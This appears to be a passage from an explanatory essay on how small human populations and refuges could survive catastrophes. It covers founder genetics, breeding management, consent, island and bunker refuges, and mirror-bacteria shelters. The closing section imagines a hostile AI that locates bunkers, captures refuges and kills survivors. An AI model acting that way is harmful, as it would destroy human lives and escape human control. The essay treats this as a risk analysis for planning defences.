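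The founders' age matters more than any genetic test. A group of 100 people aged 20 to 35, half of them women, has twice as many potential mothers as an ordinary population of 100. At 2% annual growth, this gives it a 35-year head start. But these founders would grow old together, so they would need to spread their births over many years and bring some older people with experience. Beckstead quotes Hanson's suggestion of stocking a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with the tools they find useful.

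Delaying births slows genetic loss, because fewer generations pass each century. If the average age of mothers rose from 28 to 35, a group with an effective size of 50 would reach an F of 0.077 after 280 years instead of 0.096. But with 1.5 surviving daughters per woman, yearly growth would fall from 1.45% to 1.16%. In Marin and Beluffi's starship simulations, a crew of 150 died out when births were allowed only between the ages of 35 and 40, even though women could have three children on average. Allowing births from 33 kept the population stable.

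Founders should preferably be unrelated, but there is no need to break up families. If 50 founders came as ten sets of five siblings, the average inbreeding in later generations would start about 0.02 higher, reducing survival and fertility by 3% or 4%. Refusing to admit relatives could easily do more harm if it drove away people with useful skills or a strong wish for children.

Varied ancestry reduces recessive disease, because different populations tend to carry different harmful gene variants. Suppose a harmful variant makes up 2% of the copies of a gene in one population and is absent from three others. Within the first population, 1 child in 2,500 inherits two harmful copies. If a refuge takes equal numbers from all four populations and their descendants intermarry freely, the figure falls to 1 in 40,000.

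Founders' willingness and ability to have children should count at least as much as their ancestry. Marin and Beluffi assume that 10% of women and 15% of men are infertile, which would leave about a quarter of couples unable to conceive. Founders who already have children have shown that they can, and young children brought into the refuge would immediately add to its next generation.

### Pairing by kinship

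Zoos decide which animals should breed by calculating mean kinship, an animal's average relatedness to every animal in the population, including itself. Animals with the lowest values have the fewest relatives, so their genes are the most likely to disappear. *16 Years of breed management brings substantial improvement in population genetics* credits the method to Jonathan Ballou and Robert Lacy, who showed in 1994 that it preserves more genetic variation than random mating or simply avoiding inbreeding. Experiments with fruit flies gave the same result.

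Pairing each animal with its least related partner can give poor results in the long term. Domínguez, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing mating strategies to maximize genetic diversity in the mhorr gazelle*, simulated 22 breeding strategies over 15 generations, starting from 87 captive gazelles. Strategies that paired the least related animals gave the best results in the first generation and some of the worst in the fifteenth. They produced young with little inbreeding, but many of the young were siblings or half-siblings and so had few unrelated partners. The best long-term strategies also kept the young as unrelated to one another as possible.

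Survivors could calculate kinship by hand. A newborn's kinship with any older member of the group is the average of that member's kinship with the mother and with the father, so each birth in a refuge of 150 would require about 150 averages. The results would be wrong if people concealed who a child's father was.

Rotation is a still simpler method, which *Retriever and Pointer* describes for herds and other groups in which nobody knows the parents. Keepers divide the animals into groups and move young ones from group to group in a fixed order before they breed. A refuge could do much the same if men from each clan married into the next by custom, although a very small group might then have too few eligible partners.

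These methods preserve variation among the young but cannot ensure that enough are born. *Reproductive success is predicted by social dynamics and kinship* notes that managed breeding programmes sometimes fail even to maintain numbers, perhaps because they neglect how animals live in groups. People assigned partners they did not want might also have fewer children.

### Screening, stored sperm and gene editing

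Carrier screening uses a DNA test to find people with one copy of a harmful recessive gene. If founders carry an average of 0.58 lethal genes each, as Gao and colleagues estimated for the Hutterites, rejecting every carrier of a lethal gene would exclude about 44% of candidates. This would eliminate only 15% to 19% of the three or four lethal equivalents per person, because most of the harm comes from genes with smaller effects. Warning couples who carry the same gene is more useful. If 7% of people carried a gene, each carrier would have to rule out only 7% of possible partners.

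Doctors can also test embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which combines eggs and sperm in a laboratory. The Tech Interactive's *What would be the best strategy for humans to survive* suggests using these tests to screen for diseases that become common in small founding groups, if the survivors still have the technology.

Stored sperm could do far more for genetic variation. As the number of fathers rises, the effective size approaches four times the number of women. Fifty women and 50 men have an effective size of 100, while 50 women and 500 fathers have one of 182. But the donors must father about equal numbers of children. *Framework for assessing genetic variation in livestock* (Mészáros, Curik and colleagues, 2026) reports a median ratio of effective to actual size of only 0.03 across more than 500 breeds, and explains that artificial insemination often lets a few males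 father many young.

Sperm could also substitute for immigrants over many generations. In a refuge of 50 with an effective size of 25, F would stay below about 0.08 if a fifth of births in each generation came from new, unrelated donors. Without donors, F would reach 0.18 in ten generations and keep rising. If people lived for 50 years on average, the refuge would have about one birth a year, so 56 donors would be enough for 280 years.

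The samples are difficult to keep frozen. The San Diego Frozen Zoo has stored animal cells since 1975 and keeps its collection at −196°C, according to The Biologist's *Biodiversity on ice*. Tanks at that temperature need regular refills of liquid nitrogen, and one long interruption would destroy everything in them. With a 1% chance of such an interruption each year, a collection would have a 61% chance of lasting 50 years but only a 6% chance of lasting 280. Survivors should therefore use much of the sperm in the first generation. Beckstead reports that the American shelter company Vivos planned a "Cryovault" of sperm and eggs, but its shelters were to hold only a year's food.

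Gene editing is a more distant prospect. In April 2025 the company Colossal Biosciences announced the birth of three wolf pups with 20 edits in 14 genes to make them resemble the extinct dire wolf. Later that year Cock van Oosterhout and other geneticists proposed editing endangered animals to restore gene versions that survive only in museum specimens. In principle, the same approach could restore a version of an immune gene that a human population had lost in a bottleneck. But it is poorly suited to inbreeding depression, which comes from many genes, most of them unidentified.

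Balistreri and Szocik (2026), in *Technologized Reproduction in Space*, point out that embryos are easier to edit in the laboratory than in the womb, but that some couples who use IVF get no healthy embryos. *The final frontier* raises the possibility that radical editing could prevent unedited members of a closed colony from having children with edited ones. In a small refuge, losing those potential partners could do more harm than the genetic problem the editing was meant to fix.

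The next table gives rough judgements of what each measure would need after a collapse.

| Measure | Power | Equipment | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship records or clan rotation | None | Paper, or nothing | Arithmetic, or a shared custom |
| Founders' test results | None | Printed records | Basic genetics |
| Testing later generations | Modest | DNA tests and fresh chemicals | Laboratory technician |
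| Stored sperm | Continuous | Tanks, nitrogen plant, spare parts | Refrigeration engineer; insemination itself is simple |
| Stored eggs and embryos | Continuous | The same, plus an IVF clinic and hormone drugs | Doctor and embryologist |
| Gene editing | Continuous | IVF clinic, DNA sequencer, editing chemicals | Research team |

A refuge that could still run an IVF clinic would probably also have good enough medicine to keep most children alive, which would help its growth more than the clinic would.

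### Consent and coercion

In *Out There No One Has a Right to Die*, Häyry (2026) opposes sending people on voyages that last for generations. The first crew can consent, although Häyry compares an irreversible voyage to selling oneself into slavery, which John Stuart Mill thought a free society could forbid. The crew's descendants have no choice. If births fell, leaders might order women to have children, and Häyry expects harsh conditions to encourage authoritarian rule.

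This objection applies most directly to a refuge that people occupy permanently before any disaster, because children would grow up in confinement for an event that might never happen. Planners could avoid most of the problem by letting residents leave and by using adult volunteers for fixed terms. After a catastrophe, children in the refuge would have no safer place to go, so keeping them there would be easier to defend, though forcing them to have children later would not.

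Balistreri and Szocik expect any self-sufficient settlement to pressure its members to reproduce. Leaders might choose settlers who plan to have children, or temporarily forbid births when space ran short. They also warn that people in extreme environments may come to believe that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Their solution is to replace pregnancy with artificial wombs, which would spare women its dangers. But survivors of a collapse would find such machines even harder to maintain than an IVF clinic.

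The genetic case for forcing people to have children with assigned partners is weak. Marin and Beluffi cite work on laboratory animals in which a strict rotation of mates worked as well with half as many animals as random mating among 25 pairs. A refuge could get a similar benefit by admitting twice as many founders and letting them choose their own partners. Marin and Beluffi call such control morally questionable for people, and prefer a larger crew that allows for sexual preferences and infertility.

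Compulsory childbearing would also put women's lives at risk. If one birth in 100 killed the mother, a woman who had six children would have about a 6% chance of dying in childbirth. Founders should know these risks and the group's hopes before they join. But a woman's consent at the start should not bind her for life, and it cannot bind her daughters.

When places are limited, planners can defend choosing people by age or skill, because both clearly affect whether the group survives. Choosing people for supposedly superior genes is much harder to justify, because even perfect screening for lethal genes would remove little harm. Once a refuge has enough young adults and enough people with each vital skill, a lottery among volunteers would be fairer and would tend to bring in people of varied ancestry.

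### How much growth can replace

Voluntary habits and growth can provide most of the benefit of strict control. The table starts with 100 breeding adults and follows them for ten generations:

| Family sizes and growth | Effective size | F after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| Very unequal families (Vk = 6), no growth | 50 | 0.096 |
| Random family sizes (Vk = 2), no growth | 100 | 0.049 |
| Exactly equal families, no growth | 200 | 0.025 |
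| Growth of 2% a year from an effective size of 50 | 50 at first | 0.023 |

A custom that discouraged a few people from having far more children than everyone else could halve the inbreeding. Forcing every couple to have the same number would remove only another quarter of the original amount. Population growth of 2% a year reduces inbreeding slightly more than equal family sizes would, without any control over who has children with whom.

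Growth also protects against bad years. A group of 50 growing at 2% a year has a 0.8% chance of ever falling to ten people, compared with 2% for a group of 500 growing at 1%. But growing at 2% takes about 3.5 surviving children per woman, or seven births if half the children die. Childcare and medicine that make large families safer and easier would therefore do more for a refuge than a breeding plan.

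Rapid growth cannot restore gene versions that the founders never carried. *High major histocompatibility complex class I polymorphism despite bottlenecks* simulated the founding of an island population of zebra finches from a mainland population with 35 versions of its immune genes. With ten founders, about four versions survived when the population grew by 10% at each step, and about ten when it grew by 50%. With 100 founders, more than 21 survived. Extra founders are therefore useful even if the group will grow quickly, particularly as protection against new diseases.

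A group also needs room to grow. Once a sealed shelter is full, equal family sizes, kinship records and stored sperm become more valuable the longer the group has to stay inside. Inbreeding in a group of 150 would still be slight after one or two generations, and a breeding plan would help little. If the stay lasted several centuries, a shelter for 500 would be much safer than one for 150 and would leave people far freer to choose their own partners.

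## One refuge or many, and the refuges that exist

Planners with places for 5,000 people could put everyone at one site or divide them among several. Dividing them prevents a fire or an epidemic at one site from killing everyone, but each group is smaller and more likely to fail. The better choice depends on how much each extra member improves a group's chance of survival.

### When dividing people helps

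Suppose a group's chance of long-run survival is kN, where N is its size and k is 1/10,000. A single group of 5,000 then has a 50% chance. If R equal groups share the 5,000 people and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one group survives is

1 − (1 − kN/R)^R

The chance that at least one group survives is 41% with five groups and 40% with ten. Dividing people into more groups leaves the average number of surviving groups at 0.5. But sometimes two or three groups survive together, so cases in which none survives must be more common to keep the same average.

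One large group is still best when local disasters are possible, as long as a group's chance of survival is proportional to its size. A 30% chance of losing each site lowers every group's chance by the same proportion. Several groups do better only when each is already large enough that more people would add little to its chance of survival. In the last column of the table, for example, any group of 500 or more has a 90% chance of survival if it keeps its site.

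| Groups | People in each | Chance proportional to size | The same, with a 30% risk to each site | 90% per group, with a 30% risk to each site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 50% | 35% | 63% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 44% | 32% | 86% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 41% | 30.4% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 500 | 40% | 30.0% | over 99.9% |

For any other relationship between size and survival, planners can square the chance that a half-size group fails. If the result is lower than the full group's chance of failing, two groups are safer than one.

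Growth largely determines which column is realistic. In the earlier example of a population growing at 1% a year through good and bad years, a group of 500 has a 2% chance of ever falling to ten people, and a group of 100 has a 10% chance. If bad years strike each place independently, the chance that five groups of 100 all fall that low is 1 in 100,000. If the same bad years strike all five equally, the chance is 10%, five times that of a single group of 500. Refuges therefore need different climates and food supplies, as well as distance between them. Groups of 100 would also lose skills and become inbred faster than groups of 500, so a planner with 5,000 people would do better with ten groups of 500 than with fifty of 100.

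### Contact between refuges

Separate groups are much safer if people from one site can resettle another. Suppose each of two refuges has a 10% chance of failing in any century. If nobody resettles a failed site, there is a 58% chance that at least one refuge lasts 1,000 years. If the survivors restore the lost refuge by the end of each century, humanity dies out only when both fail in the same century, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years rises to 90%.

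Contact also slows inbreeding. Conservation biologists often recommend one migrant per generation, a rule that comes from a balance between drift and migration. Let m be the share of a group that arrives from elsewhere each generation, and let F measure the group's inbreeding relative to all the groups combined. Drift adds (1 − F)/(2Ne) to F each generation, and migration removes about 2mF. The two are equal when

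F = 1/(1 + 4Ne·m)

Ne·m is the number of migrants who breed, so one migrant per generation keeps F at about 0.2 whatever the group's size. As *1 migrant needed to prevent genetic divergence* points out, one migrant is 1% of a group of 100 but only 0.1% of a group of 1,000. The larger group needs a smaller share because it drifts more slowly.

One migrant per generation stops groups from drifting far apart, but it allows an inbreeding coefficient (F) of about 0.2, which is too high for a refuge. With three or four lethal equivalents per person, that much inbreeding would eventually reduce survival and fertility by 26% to 33%, enough to stop the growth of a group that would otherwise grow by 1% a year. Five migrants per generation would keep F near 0.05 and the reduction at 7% to 9%.

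The formula also assumes many groups of constant size, and migrants who have as many children as everyone else. Real populations fluctuate, which lowers their effective size relative to the head count. *Is one migrant per generation sufficient* (Vucetich and Waite, 2000) examined 44 animal populations and found that about 60% fluctuated enough to need more than ten immigrants per generation, and about 25% enough to need more than twenty.

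However, every visitor might bring a disease. If each visit had a 1% chance of bringing a fatal epidemic past quarantine, ten visits per generation would give a 63% chance of such an epidemic within ten generations. If the ten visitors in each generation came as one party, the chance would fall to about 10%, assuming that people who travel together have mostly been exposed to the same infections.

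Refuges can also delay contact with one another, because inbreeding builds up slowly. A closed group with an effective size of 50 adds only about 0.01 to F each generation, whereas an epidemic can kill everyone in weeks. Staying apart for the first 30 years and exchanging marriage partners later would avoid most of the conflict between preventing epidemics and limiting inbreeding, unless a group was so small that its young people had nobody to marry.

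### Islands

Large islands already hold far more people than any plausible minimum viable population, and those people are an ordinary mix of ages and sexes. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people each. A follow-up, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, combined 14 international indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored highest at 0.71, followed by New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58.

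Quarantine protected some islands during the influenza pandemic of 1918–19. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings* describes a study of 11 South Pacific jurisdictions, four of which enforced strict border controls, including five to seven days of quarantine for ships. These four delayed the disease by 3 to 30 months and had lower death rates. The original study, *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic*, could not establish why later epidemics killed fewer people, but the virus may have become milder.

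The evidence from COVID-19 on closing borders is mixed. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* compared 193 jurisdictions and found fewer excess deaths in those that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, and in islands with strict borders. The link between strict borders and fewer deaths on islands weakened after adjustment for government corruption, so competent administration may explain part of it. *Did border closures slow SARS-CoV-2?* found no significant slowing of new cases after island countries closed their borders. But cases were already rising before the complete closures, and closing a border cannot keep out a virus that has already arrived. A refuge therefore has to close before anyone knows how dangerous the disease is, or stay closed all the time.

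Places with land borders can also serve as refuges. *Pandemic refuges* looks at the first two years of COVID-19 and treats China and Western Australia as successful refuges.

Modern islands are vulnerable as refuges because they depend on trade. In March 2026, Wilson and Ragnarsson noted in *Resiliency Examples to Global Catastrophic Risk among Island Jurisdictions* that New Zealand exports large amounts of food, but its farms rely on diesel, all of which is imported, and also use imported seeds, fertiliser and machinery. Boyd and Wilson (2022) warned in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* that failures in such systems could cause a rapid breakdown of society.

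A fuel crisis centred on the Strait of Hormuz tested this dependence in 2026. In Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, Boyd said that researchers had identified the fuel problem years earlier and that New Zealand still had no public register of such risks. The fuel problem matters greatly for New Zealanders and for the survival of an industrial society somewhere, but less for the survival of the species, because New Zealand would still have over 50,000 people after losing 99% of its population.

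### Isolated peoples, submarines and bunkers

Beckstead cites an estimate of more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. They live without modern technology, and their isolation protects them from many epidemics. But many of the groups are very small, and an outside disease that reached them could be devastating because they lack immunity. They might also be slow to repopulate the rest of the world. Vaniver compares them with the Polynesians, whose expansion across the Pacific once stopped for more than a thousand years.

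Most other refuges would only delay the problem of finding food:

| Refuge | People | Mix of sexes | Time without new supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large islands | Hundreds of thousands to millions | Ordinary | Indefinite for some food; much less for fuel and machinery |
| Isolated peoples | Often under 120 per group | Ordinary | Indefinite |
| US nuclear submarines | Over 100 per crew | Mostly men | About 90 days |
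| Swiss public bunkers | Over 8 million places | Ordinary | 4.5 months |
| Radius private shelters | 8–200 adults each | Depends on the buyers | 6 months to 5 years |

The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, so their crews numbered at least 6,000. The crews were mostly men, and most of them would have to find partners ashore. Mount Weather, one of the bunkers meant to keep the American government running after a nuclear attack, was also all-male when it opened.

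Bunkers also work only if people are inside before the danger reaches them. An infection that spreads for months without symptoms could enter with the first arrivals. Living there permanently would solve this, but few people want to. Vaniver asked roughly 25 people with a professional interest in shelters whether they would live in one or move their family there, and nobody raised a hand.

### The case against building more

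Beckstead argues that a refuge matters for human survival only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside live through it, and they can then help recovery in a way that nobody outside could. Few disasters meet all three conditions. Hostile AI would kill the people inside as well. Earthquakes and hurricanes would leave most of the world untouched. After a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, people outside would have far more food, tools and skills than the people in any bunker.

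The main exception is a pandemic engineered to kill everyone, and even then the attacker would have to infect the uncontacted peoples. Beckstead also considers cobalt bombs, hypothetical nuclear weapons that would spread long-lasting radioactive dust. Cobalt-60 loses half its radioactivity every 5.26 years, so a thousandfold drop would take about 53 years, far longer than any existing bunker's food would last. Nobody is publicly known to have built such a bomb, and spreading the dust evenly enough to kill everyone would be difficult.

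The charity evaluator GiveWell paid for an early version of this research. In *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014), Open Philanthropy found the research's pessimism persuasive and recommended work on other approaches.

Interest revived after COVID-19, and specialists met near Oxford in August 2022 to discuss shelters. *Sheltering humanity against x-risk* (Korhonen, 2022) summarises the discussions, which favoured strengthening whole societies and supporting isolated communities over building bunkers for a few. Vaniver, who also took part, later called the weekend a "successful failure" because it established that shelters had little value. Pitcairn and North Sentinel Island already serve as refuges, so a new shelter would add one more to several. If a ship reaches Pitcairn about once a year and a pandemic spreads unnoticed for six months, the islanders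 have an even chance of hearing about it before anyone lands.

Vaniver liked the idea of a country with compulsory national service for both sexes running a self-sufficient island farm. Conscientious objectors would staff it on 19-month tours and quarantine on arrival. Everyone there would be a young adult, which suits population growth but leaves the group short of experience. The difficulty would be finding a manager who took quarantine seriously when there was no emergency.

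Beckstead himself gives the best reply for disasters that leave many people alive. Scattered survivors might struggle to organise, whereas a refuge would have people, food and skills in one place. If food ran short everywhere, a secret, well-stocked refuge could also avoid sharing its supplies so widely that nobody had enough. Vaniver accepts that survivors who could read our records might rebuild thousands of years sooner. These points give more reason to expect a faster recovery than to think a refuge would prevent extinction.

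Existing refuges could all fail for the same reason, so a new one is most useful if it withstands something that the others cannot. Suppose islands and isolated peoples together have a 99% chance of preserving humanity through a pandemic. A new shelter that would survive half of the remaining cases adds only half a percentage point. If some other disaster left those refuges with a 20% chance, a shelter that would survive half of the remaining cases would add 40 points.

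### Shelters against mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria could be such a disaster. *The Four Pillars*, a plan for defence against biological catastrophes, warns that they might spread worldwide within months. Because they could persist in soil and dust, distance from other people would give no protection, and the uncontacted peoples would be among the most exposed. Finland and Switzerland have bomb shelters that can filter air, but these have room for only about 0.2% of the world's population and would protect people only while the food lasted.

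Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, although *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reported that preventing it was proving difficult. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described a possible way to detect it. Early detection would make shelters more useful by giving people time to get inside.

In *Fønix*, Horn (2022) launched a project to build a refuge against biological weapons that could cause extinction. The design that followed is an inflatable plastic tent inside a larger building. A fan draws air through several filters in a row and keeps the pressure higher inside the tent than outside, so air leaks outwards.

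To keep the chance of even one bacterium entering the tent to 1% a year, the filters would have to let through no more than one in 10^14. The design assumes 10 million bacteria per cubic metre of air, about the highest level on record in dust storms. Four people would need up to 100,000 cubic metres of air a year, which would contain a trillion (10^12) bacteria. In tests at Los Alamos, filters in series let through one particle in 10^12 on average and one in 10^10 at worst. At those rates, between one and 100 bacteria would enter the tent each year.

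Going outside would be far more dangerous. The best protective suit the designers found lets in one particle in 50,000, so its wearer would inhale about 170 bacteria an hour in the same air.

The claimed cost of a tent refuge is about $10,000 a person. The itemised materials for a six-person tent come to $46,400, or about $7,700 a person, without labour. At $10,000 each, places for 500 people would cost only $5 million. But 500 people in more than 80 tents would form a single population only if they could move safely between tents to marry, and they would have to grow food indoors once their stores ran out. Some existing antibiotics would probably still work against mirror bacteria, but they could not save the world's crops.

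*The Four Pillars* accepts that people cannot stay inside indefinitely and aims to keep society running instead. It proposes stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers, at a cost of less than $500 million for 30 million Americans, and teaching people to turn ordinary buildings into clean rooms. Its target for those buildings is to cut the number of bacteria by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. The tent's target factor is at least a billion times larger, because its designers assume that a single bacterium is fatal and that the air is always as dirty as in the worst dust storms. Nobody knows how many mirror bacteria it would take to kill a person. If it takes thousands, cheap measures could save far more people than tents, but if one is enough, even the tents may not be good enough.

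### Why a hostile AI defeats most refuges

A large population does little to protect a refuge from an AI that hunts survivors, and Beckstead thinks such an AI would probably have little trouble killing them. An attacker could find a bunker from its heat, its air intakes or its construction records, and a bunker for 5,000 people is easier to find than one for 50. Blocking the air supply would kill everyone in either.

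Dividing people among many sites would help less than the formula for independent groups predicts. An AI that captured one refuge could learn from its maps, radios and prisoners where to find the others. Travel between refuges to exchange marriage partners and resettle lost sites would also reveal their locations. Survivors would have to choose between hiding and staying in contact, and small groups that hid for centuries would face all the dangers of inbreeding and chance.

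Refuges could still help if the AI soon stopped functioning or if other people were still fighting it. While the fighting lasted, a few well-hidden sites with several years of food would be more useful than a large settlement with fields, though the settlement would do much better after an ordinary pandemic.
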